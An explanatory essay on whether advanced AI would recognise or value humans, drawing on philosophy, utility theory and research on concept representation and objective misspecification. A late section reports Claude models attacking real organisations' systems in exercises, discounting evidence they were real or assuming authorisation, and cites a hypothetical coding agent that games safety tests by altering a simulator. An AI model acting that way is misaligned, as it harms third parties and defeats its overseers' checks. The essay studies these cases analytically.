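# Whether AI Systems Would Recognise or Value Humans

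## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People often argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because it might ignore humans and other living things. An AI system pursuing some aim could harm people without any ill will if they were in the way or depended on something it could use, and nothing in the system counted against harming them. This argument belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how powerful AI systems could do damage and how to prevent it, but most of the ideas behind it come from the older fields of ethics, economics and the philosophy of mind.

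### Three versions of the claim

People who say that an AI would not recognise or value humans can mean quite different things by it.

The claim may mean that the AI does not notice humans as a distinct kind of thing. Its description of the world might include masses, temperatures and network traffic, but no category that distinguishes people from other objects. We can call this version blindness.

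Or they may mean that the AI knows what people are, can predict what they will do and can talk with them, but gives their interests no weight when it makes decisions. This is indifference, which does not require any gap in the AI's knowledge. A system that talks a pensioner out of their savings has a good working model of the pensioner, so its success would be evidence against blindness but not against indifference.

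The remaining version, incapacity, holds that no AI, regardless of its goals, can care about anything, including humans, because caring takes feelings, or a body, or a life to lose. Some people find this reassuring. In 2015 a computing teacher told the physicist Stephen Hawking that software has "no motives, no sentience, and no evil morality" and merely optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking did not dispute this in his reply, which Tegmark (2015) published in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He answered that the real risk is competence, not malice, because a very capable system will be very good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. On that view, a machine can do harm without caring about anything in the teacher's sense.

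### The builder and the anthill

Hawking gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it. The person need not hate ants for the project to go ahead and drown them.

A smaller building job shows how this differs from hostility. Suppose a builder can lay a straight drive through an anthill for £10,000 or a curved one around it for £10,300. Each route's score is minus its cost, plus *w* if the ants survive, where *w* is what their survival is worth to the builder in pounds. The straight route scores −10,000 and the curved one −10,300 + *w*.

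An indifferent builder, for whom *w* is zero, takes the straight route to save £300, and the ants die. If the prices are swapped, the same builder takes the curved route and the ants live. The ants don't affect the decision in either case. A builder who hates ants, with *w* at −1,000, destroys the nest at either set of prices, and one who is fond of them, with *w* at 1,000, spares it at either. Because an indifferent builder has no feelings about ants, predicting what will happen to them requires knowing about the ground and the costs.

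This builder has seen the nest. A digger driver who never noticed it would be a case of blindness, and the digger itself would be a case of incapacity. The ants die in all three cases, but saving them would require a different action in each. A warning sign might stop the driver but not the builder, who might respond to a fine. Somebody would have to steer the digger away from the nest.

The comparison leaves out that people decide how to train an AI and what to train it for, whereas ants play no part in producing builders. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how much control this gives people over the result.

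### The terms of the argument

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used much the same definition in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He added that it makes no difference whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers, genetic algorithms or anything else.

An agent's objective, or utility function, ranks outcomes from worst to best. Economists write it as a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, as the builder's score did. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it calculates a total for each action by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Few real agents do this calculation, but economists justify the model with a theorem that an agent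 whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it does. Omohundro gives the example of someone who fails these conditions by preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, burning fuel, and never end up better off by their own standards.

In this notation, an agent is indifferent to people if *u* assigns the same number to any two outcomes that differ only in what happens to people.

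A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anybody wants to do, but most people do because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want. An agent whose final goals don't involve people may still pay them close attention, because it can have many instrumental goals that concern them, such as keeping its repair staff content or keeping its opponents ignorant. Decent behaviour towards humans is therefore weak evidence that a system values them.

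Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Alignment differs from concern for every being that deserves it. A machine that did exactly what Hawking's dam engineer wanted would be well aligned with the engineer but would still drown the ants. Ethicists call a being a moral patient if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Nobody disputes that humans are moral patients, and many philosophers include other animals, usually because they are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad.

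Much of the current debate concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. It gets its behaviour in two stages. In the first, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network. At each point the network gives every possible next word, or fragment of a word, a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Nothing at this stage rewards kindness or helpfulness, and the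 network is trained to predict the words of swindlers as well as those of good people.

Further training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its replies, and set it tasks with a checkable result, such as computer code that must pass a test. They then adjust the weights to favour whatever scores well. Hawking's correspondent spoke of a function "that we ourselves wrote and designed". For an LLM, that is true of the penalties and grades used in training, but nobody writes a utility function into the finished model. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out what it pursues, if "pursue" is the right word.

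### From Butler's letter to the present

People speculated about how machines would treat them before electronic computers existed. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, which Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory to clocks and steam engines, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He predicted that humans would in time be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon*.

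Butler predicted that the machines, free of jealousy and greed, would treat people kindly, and that people would probably be better off tame than wild. He reasoned that machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build the next generation, so their interests and ours were inseparable. This instrumental reason to look after people is enough for his argument. But Butler recognised that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which he thought people wanted more than anything to bring about. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately, in a tone that is hard to take entirely seriously.

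The best-known sentence on the subject is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It appears in Yudkowsky's chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) as "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you", and goes on to say that you are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. The more familiar version, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", comes from a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). Yudkowsky's website also carries the text as a draft for the book, with a 2007 copyright notice. The journalist Tom Chivers took the title of a 2019 book from the draft's wording. In *Book Review*, a blog post on Chivers's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the sentence by pointing to what humans did to woolly mammoths and moas as a by-product of pursuing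 other things.

People usually quote the sentence without its context. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that had mastered molecular nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky wrote that this would kill people unless the AI specifically considered what would happen to biology and people when making its choices. The passage is about an indifferent AI with almost unlimited power, so it does not settle what an indifferent AI with ordinary powers would do.

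At about the same time, Omohundro made a more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (posted in 2007 and published in February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody takes explicit steps to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the field two of its standard terms. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to the general public, and Aaronson mentions Bill Gates, Elon Musk and government officials among those who took up the subject after it.

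The fullest recent statement of the claim for general readers is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They describe modern AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted", because developers end up with a mass of weights rather than a program that somebody wrote line by line. Soares put the claim most plainly in an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that if AIs do not care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

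### Who holds the claim now

Yudkowsky and Soares are the claim's most prominent defenders. Like Hawking, they argue that AI would be indifferent to humans. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect that building superhuman AI would, by default, lead to the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also given prominent warnings. All of them assume that a very capable AI would know what humans are.

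The opposition is more mixed. The biophysicist Gregory Stock does not believe in the doomsday scenarios. An extract from Stock's 2026 book was titled *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, which is close to Butler's reason for expecting good treatment. Yet Stock grants that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to such machines, which could dispose of them without meaning to. Among the published critics of the 2025 book, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, and also Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose joint reply is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Critics of the book do not always reject the claim, since a reader can think an indifferent AI possible, or even likely, and still doubt that everyone would die. Aaronson said in 2019 that he did not know whether the risk was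 worth worrying about even over 500 years.

Writers also disagree about whether incapacity matters at all. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, "wants" to win, and leave the answer to how the reader defines the word. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet against their book, argues that what an AI will do depends on whether it can want anything, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if it can.

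## What it means to recognise a human

People who ask whether an AI would recognise humans may mean any of four things. A system detects a person if it senses that someone is there. It models a person if it predicts what they will do by treating them as an agent with their own aims and beliefs. It has a goal that refers to people if the goal is about them, and it values people if it gives their interests weight for their own sake. A system that can't detect or model people is blind, in the sense used above.

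### How the four come apart

A driverless car detects a pedestrian when its software marks off part of a camera image and labels it "pedestrian". A crude car could brake for anything with that label without predicting anything. A better one predicts the pedestrian's path, but if it uses only their speed and direction, it treats them much like a rolling ball. It begins to model a person when it predicts that someone who has seen the car will probably wait at the kerb.

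A chess engine, by contrast, predicts an opponent's replies by assuming that the opponent will choose whatever is best for their own side, but nothing in the program represents a player. It would calculate the same replies if no opponent were present. A system can therefore predict choices in a narrow field without detecting anybody, so it does not have to meet the four senses of recognition in order.

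A con man, like an AI system that talks a pensioner out of their savings, models his victim in detail but is after the money. He would be just as happy to get it from a faulty cash machine, so his final goal doesn't refer to the victim. If he wanted to see that particular victim humiliated, his goal would refer to them, but he still wouldn't value them.

The utility function *u* makes these last distinctions exact. A goal refers to people if *u* gives different numbers to some pair of outcomes that differ only in what happens to people. It values them if the higher number goes to the outcome in which their interests fare better. Since the outcomes are otherwise identical, no further benefit to the agent can explain the preference. The builder who hated ants had a goal that referred to them, but only the builder who was fond of ants valued them.

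A goal that refers to people can also leave some of them out. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Yet a robot overseer on the planet Solaria attacks a visiting ship's captain, D.G. According to Asimov Wiki's *Robots and Empire*, the overseer had a modified definition of "human" that covered only people who spoke with a Solarian accent. It found its targets easily and overpowered the robot defending them. The First Law was still in force, but it didn't apply to D.G., who points out that the Solarians have endangered themselves too. A system can use one category to predict people and a different one in its goal. Making the goal refer to the right beings is a separate problem, which the next section discusses.

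### Whether good prediction requires a model of people

The usual argument that a very capable AI would recognise people is that it would make too many mistakes if it could not detect and model them. Most of what an AI in the human world would need to predict, such as traffic, prices and the messages it receives, depends on what people do.

Suppose a delivery robot has to predict whether an obstacle will get out of its way. Half the obstacles are people, who move nine times out of ten, and half are parked bicycles, which are gone one time in ten. A robot that can't tell them apart does best by giving every obstacle a probability of 0.5. Under the −log *p* penalty used to train LLMs, its average penalty is about 0.69 per prediction. A robot that can tell them apart can assign 0.9 to people and 0.1 to bicycles, which lowers the average to about 0.33. Any training procedure that lowers the penalty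 will push the robot towards making the distinction, whether or not the engineers thought of it.

The pressure is greater for LLMs because nearly all their training text was written by people. How a ransom note continues, for example, depends on what its writer wants and how much the writer thinks the reader will pay. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives some direct evidence that this pressure has an effect. In the study, LLMs inferred concepts from examples in a prompt, and the researchers examined the models' internal representations. These converged on a shared structure that predicted people's judgements and resembled patterns of human brain activity, although the models had learned only by predicting text.

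In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and LLMs represent about 4,400 word concepts. Models trained on language alone did not recover the features tied to the senses and movement. Such a model might be better at predicting what someone will say about a burn than at representing the burn itself.

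A more serious problem for the argument is that training rewards only the distinctions that matter for the task. A program that predicts how proteins fold does not need a category for persons. Engineers who design stadium exits sometimes treat a crowd as a flow of particles, which works well unless people in the crowd act on plans of their own. So the argument shows that a system will model people to the extent that their individual aims affect what it has to predict. This conclusion is weak for narrow tools but strong for a system that negotiates, persuades or has to anticipate opposition, and people usually have those abilities in mind when they call a future AI dangerous.

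### Living things as a category in current models

Researchers can test whether current AI systems treat living things as a separate group. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used a standard psychology task in which the subject picks the odd one out of three objects, such as a wolf, a spaniel and a hammer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 worked from written descriptions and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 from pictures. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 everyday objects, and the researchers had the same number of judgements from 12,340 people.

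They then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would reproduce the choices. If *x*ᵢ is the list for object *i*, the similarity of two objects is *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model assumes that the probability of *k* being the odd one out is

exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)].

The fitting allowed no negative numbers and pushed most entries to zero. Most of the 66 entries the researchers kept had an obvious meaning, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

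The models' lists reflected object categories, though nobody had told the models about categories. Du and colleagues tested this on 1,112 of the objects by leaving out one at a time and assigning it to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average list. This gave the right category for 83.4% of objects with GPT-3.5's lists, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with those from people, compared with about 10% for guessing. Animals formed a group in all three sets of lists. GPT-3.5's also had separate entries for wild animals and livestock, a division absent from the human lists.

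Both models are now old. The test's 18 categories include animals, plants and body parts, but not persons. The study is good evidence that models trained on human language group living things as people do, but it gives little evidence about whether they distinguish humans from other living things.

Systems that learn from pictures alone do worse. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked vision models to pick the odd one out of three pictures of broadly different kinds of thing. The models agreed with the majority human answer between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 62% for people's agreement with each other. One widely used model represented pictures of lizards as similar to those of some plants and fruits because the textures, colours or backgrounds were alike. In *Teaching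 AI to see the world more like we do*, two of the researchers, Lampinen and Greff (2025), report that most people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, while most of the vision models picked the cat.

When the team trained these models further on a large set of imitated human judgements, agreement rose to between 66% and 69%. The retrained models also did better at ordinary tasks, improving on 32 of 40 tests that involved learning categories from one labelled picture of each. This supports the argument from prediction, because human-like categories turned out to be useful. But ordinary training had not produced those categories, which counts against the argument.

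The training objective seems to explain much of the difference. A network that only has to tell close neighbours apart gets little reward for representing what a dog and a fish have in common. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that small networks that learned to sort pictures into just eight broad classes developed representations like those of people. Coarse training beat fine-grained training in every object category the researchers examined, including animals. A vision system that groups lizards with fruit is therefore fairly easy to correct if someone notices the error.

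*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) provides the closest evidence about people in particular. Linguists use "animacy" to mean the distinction between living or acting things and everything else, but the animate words in this study were all nouns for people, such as "engineer" or "farmer". A reader expects a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and something like a storm after "The bridge was flooded by the". Four small open models gave the right kind of word for both sentences in such a pair 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

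The researchers then used the successful pairs to locate the distinction in the network. They ran a model on the "flooded" sentence while replacing the signals on selected internal connections with those from the "inspected" sentence. If the model now favoured person nouns, those connections carried the distinction. In Qwen 3, fewer than 2% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. In the other models, it took 7% to 13%, more than researchers have found for simpler abilities. Cutting the 20 most important connections destroyed the effect in every model. But when Punzo and colleagues switched to new sentences and to names instead of common nouns, the same sets of connections were right only 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the whole models.

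These small models distinguish people from inanimate causes and use the distinction, but they don't seem to have a single internal representation of it that works for every purpose. A network can model people without one, but its absence would complicate any attempt to define a goal in terms of the network's own representation of "human".

### An observer thousands of times faster

AI systems might also fail to recognise humans if they think much faster than we do. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that life helps to regulate the Earth, argued in the book *Novacene* (2019) that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he estimated that they would think roughly 10,000 times as fast as us, about the same as the gap between us and plants. He wrote in Nautilus'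 *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* that they would be likely to "see us as we see plants" and that negotiation between the two sides is almost impossible to imagine.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a larger number in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, which starts from the claim that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. Critch shows people a slow-motion film of a crowd and asks them to picture a digital civilisation surrounded by "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" human objects. The people in the film already look almost like statues, although one commenter calculated that it was slowed only about 26 times.

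One second of human time would last a cyborg nearly three hours at Lovelock's ratio and 116 days at Critch's. An observer at Critch's ratio who watched a person for what felt like an hour would see about a third of a millisecond of human life. That is too short for a blink to begin, so the observer could not tell the person from a waxwork from that hour alone.

But the observer can keep watching for longer than an hour. People worked out that glaciers flow and continents drift, and a gardener who has never seen a bean plant move still knows that it will climb. Slow things are, if anything, easier to predict, because there is more time to calculate between movements. Word-processing software already handles input that is very slow relative to the computer running it. A processor running at a billion cycles a second goes through about 200 million cycles between a fast typist's keystrokes.

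Several readers of Critch's post doubted the factor of 10 million, because fast computation produces heat and because large AI models run far more slowly than the transistors in them. Others pointed out that an AI acting in the physical world has to wait for machines, chemical reactions and people. One commenter thought the film misleading because it suggests that an AI would have our concepts and merely run faster. The commenter thought trouble was more likely to come from the AI having different concepts.

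Even if these objections hold, an AI system could recognise humans without valuing them. Critch's closing comparison is with human civilisation, which "doesn't show much regard for plants or wildlife or insects", though botanists know a great deal about plants. A fast system might understand people but find them tiresomely slow to deal with, and so prefer arrangements that do without them. The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* quotes Lovelock's *Novacene* as saying that we need not be afraid, because the new beings will at first need us and the rest of organic life to keep the planet cool. That is an instrumental reason of the kind Butler gave in 1863, and like his it holds only while humans are useful.

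### Ants as the designers

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the commenter's worry about concepts its fullest treatment in his chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants had somehow been able to align humans with ant interests and asks what success would look like, whereas most writers who use the ant comparison ask how the stronger party will treat the weaker. In his scenario, humans must do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. Looking after ants as we see fit doesn't count, because people who talk of aligning AI usually expect to keep some say in what it does.

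The chapter presents seven imaginary memoirs by ant-aligned humans. In the first, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction. When a disease arrives, they keep building and spearing while the colonies collapse, because nobody gave them a reason to study disease. In another, the humans have more freedom and use it to breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the nests and enjoy killing them, something no ant could have foreseen or could understand afterwards.

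Conitzer then restricts what the humans may do. In one case, they may study the world but must act only in ways that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, and watch the colonies die because they are not allowed to use an antifungal treatment. In another, they may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting one species on one planet. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, because an ant that could understand physics would no longer be much like an ant.

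The problem in the memoirs is that instructions written in ant concepts don't cover the situations that a much more intelligent helper will face. The humans can see ants, and most of them understand ants far better than ants do. Their aims also concern ants, at least through the anteaters. A goal can therefore refer to a group of beings, in terms those beings would accept, and still serve them badly.

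The comparison with ants may be too pessimistic about humans. Humans have language and can learn, so an AI might be able to explain the options to us slowly. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence stops just above the human level, but sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important, citing a century of difficulty interpreting quantum physics. Unlike ants, people can also ask for whatever they would want if they knew more. This makes the Council's job less absurd in our case, though the Council would still have to work out how to do it.

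Conitzer also considers an AI that surpasses us in every intellectual respect but has no access to what it is like to be human. It would resemble the scientist in the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room and never seen red. If such an AI is possible, part of modelling humans can't be supplied by any amount of prediction. Valuing humans may not require that part. A man can give weight to the pain of childbirth, which he will never feel, and vote for better maternity wards. He may still get details wrong, and the AI would have to keep asking us about far more than he does.

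### When a model discounts the evidence

Some real incidents complicate the idea that a system either can or can't detect humans. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the exercise had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it one, so the systems and the people who owned them were real.

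The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three instances, about 1% of its actions. It was able to recognise real systems but rarely did so during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

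This could have been a failure to detect people or a failure to value them. Let *g* be the value the model places on finishing the task, *p* the probability it assigns to the people being real, and *h* the weight it gives to harming them. An agent of the kind described earlier continues whenever *g* > *p* × *h*. A very small *p* and a very small *h* both lead it to continue, so that behaviour alone doesn't show which failure occurred. Raising *p* and seeing whether the model stops can distinguish them.

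The investigators did this by editing the record of the run and letting the model continue. At one point, stronger signs of reality raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on with out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. This suggests either a small *h* or a written belief that had little connection to whatever was driving the behaviour. When the investigators added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never took its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The added line would not have stopped the model from taking that route if *h* were zero.

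It is less clear whether *h* attaches to the people or to a rule about staying inside the exercise. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Sensitivity to permission is worth having, but it differs from concern for the people an attack would affect.

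These models could detect and model people, but whether they did so depended partly on the goal they were already pursuing. The claim that advanced AI would fail to recognise humans therefore cannot rest on detection or modelling alone. Narrow systems do fail to notice people, and capable ones apparently do too when partway through a task, but clearer evidence largely corrects this. A system that could never notice people would also be easy for them to outwit, because it could not anticipate their attempts to switch it off. Anyone who makes the claim about a system capable enough to be dangerous has to show that its goals would leave people out, or would refer to them without giving their interests any weight.

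## How a goal can leave humans out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if an outcome has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values. When people care about one of the rest, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because that included his food.

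Most objectives someone might give a machine, such as delivering parcels or lowering a factory's costs, don't mention human life. An employer can leave it out when instructing an employee because the employee already cares whether anyone gets hurt. An optimiser with only the objective will treat everything outside it as available to use.

### A town without water

Suppose a planner divides 100 units of river water a day between crops and a power station. If *c* units go to crops and *p* to power, the planner's score is √*c* + √*p*, so each extra unit for either use adds less than the one before. A town on the same river needs one unit for drinking, but the designer forgot about it.

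The highest-scoring plan cuts off the town's water and gives 50 units each to crops and power, for a score of 14.14. Leaving the town its one unit would lower the score by about half a per cent, to 14.07.

The town gets no water because any plan that left it some could be improved. Moving a drop from the town to the crops raises the score, and the score doesn't include the town's loss. This applies only to a planner that keeps looking for improvements. One that stopped at a score of 14 would need only 98 units and might well leave the other two in the river.

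The designer now adds a rule that the town must get at least one unit. The planner supplies exactly one, with nothing to spare for a heatwave. Fish downstream of the town need five units left in the river, but they get none because no rule covers them. After a second rule protects the fish, the planner can still meet the town's quota with runoff from the fields that is full of fertiliser, because the objective measures only the quantity of water.

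Of the things an objective leaves out, those in danger are the ones that compete with it for something and contribute little to it. The planner has no use for the town hall's paint, so it leaves the paint alone. If the power station's workers live in the town and the planner can predict that they will stop coming to work without water, it will send them water to keep the power station running.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

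Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world is described by a list of *L* numbers, one for each thing a person cares about, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising one number eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy, or stand-in objective, that depends on only *J* of the *L* numbers, and the robot improves the proxy as much as possible.

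If the world settles into a final state, every number missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, by the same argument as for the drop of water. The lowest value may be tolerable, so this isn't always a disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which leaving numbers out of the proxy leads to disaster. Under those conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any chosen level, however low, whichever numbers the proxy includes, provided that some omitted number can fall far enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns of the kind in the river example are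 often enough to ensure this.

The paper illustrates the model with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Overall utility rises at first, so anyone who checked early would conclude that the proxy was working, but it then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of these four goals.

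The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes, that the robot optimises it completely, and that the things it omits draw on the same resources as the things it includes. The paper's remedies drop some of these assumptions. If the robot can't change anything the proxy omits, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the designer then has to protect a large set of things without knowing what they are.

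Alternatively, the person can watch the robot and keep updating the proxy. If the robot might do anything that raises the proxy, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a great deal to raise the proxy slightly. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can do better by repeatedly telling it to work on whatever currently matters most. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. In the river example, somebody would have to notice the dry taps and be able to correct the plan before anyone died.

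Designers also leave things out before they write any objective. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes proxies at every stage of building a model, with the chosen task standing in for a real problem and the training data and tests standing in for the world. A policing system, for example, might predict where crime is most likely, which is only a proxy for what the police hope to achieve.

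### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers will never finish fixing the omissions in a sufficiently capable agent's objective. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could rule out either trick once they had thought of it, but there are far too many possible tricks to list.

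The paper puts a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and any given outcome is within the agent's reach with probability *a*. If a fraction *q* of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe result with probability *v*, the objective must carry at least

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

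bits of information about the designer's preferences. The part in square brackets measures how much better than chance the agent has to do. The factor 1/*a* is there because most of the safe outcomes that a designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply many alternatives.

If *v* is 0.5, *q* is one in a thousand and *a* is one in a million, the limit is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is roughly the text of a novel, which any designer could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

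The theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are more regular than that. People who don't want one town to run out of water don't want it to happen to the next town either. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they argue that it would still need a prohibitive amount of instruction. But a system that had learned what human preferences have in common would generalise between groups too, so neither version shows that such a system would need an impossible amount of instruction.

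They also find that an agent under limited optimisation pressure can be both safe and useful, like the planner that stopped at 14. They leave open whether their result applies to LLMs whose weights stay fixed during use, since those systems aren't explicitly optimising an outcome at that point.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

Naming humans in the objective may not be a lasting remedy. An objective can refer only to things in the agent's ontology, the set of things and categories the agent uses to describe the world, and a capable agent will revise its ontology as it learns.

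Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects. Its new description is more accurate, but its old goal may have no meaning in it.

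De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old utility function. If φ is the translation and *U* the old function, the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). When the translation is uncertain, φ gives probabilities over old states, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc searches for two translations, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back to get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The translated models should also agree about what the agent will see. A computer adjusts both translations to minimise the total mismatch.

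He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor had four squares, its sensor showed only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal was to stand at the right end. The model was then corrected to five squares. The best translation matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It treated the new middle square as about half the old second square and half the old third. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as common sense would suggest.

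The method would give a stranger answer if the agent's goal had been to stand in the old second square. The new second square would be worth 1, but the middle one would be worth about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from how the squares connect and what the agent can see from them, which have nothing to do with why somebody wanted the agent in the second square.

The same could happen to a goal about people. An agent's early model might contain people as basic objects, while a later one contains only cells, or patterns of information in brains. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's own sensory inputs, which don't change when its model does. He rejects this because the agent could then satisfy the goal by tampering with its inputs.

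### Values about things nobody can see

A similar difficulty arises even if the agent's ontology never changes, because that ontology may differ from ours. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly. For example, you see a friend's smile, which might be a grimace, and infer happiness as part of the explanation for it. Statisticians call such an inferred quantity a latent variable.

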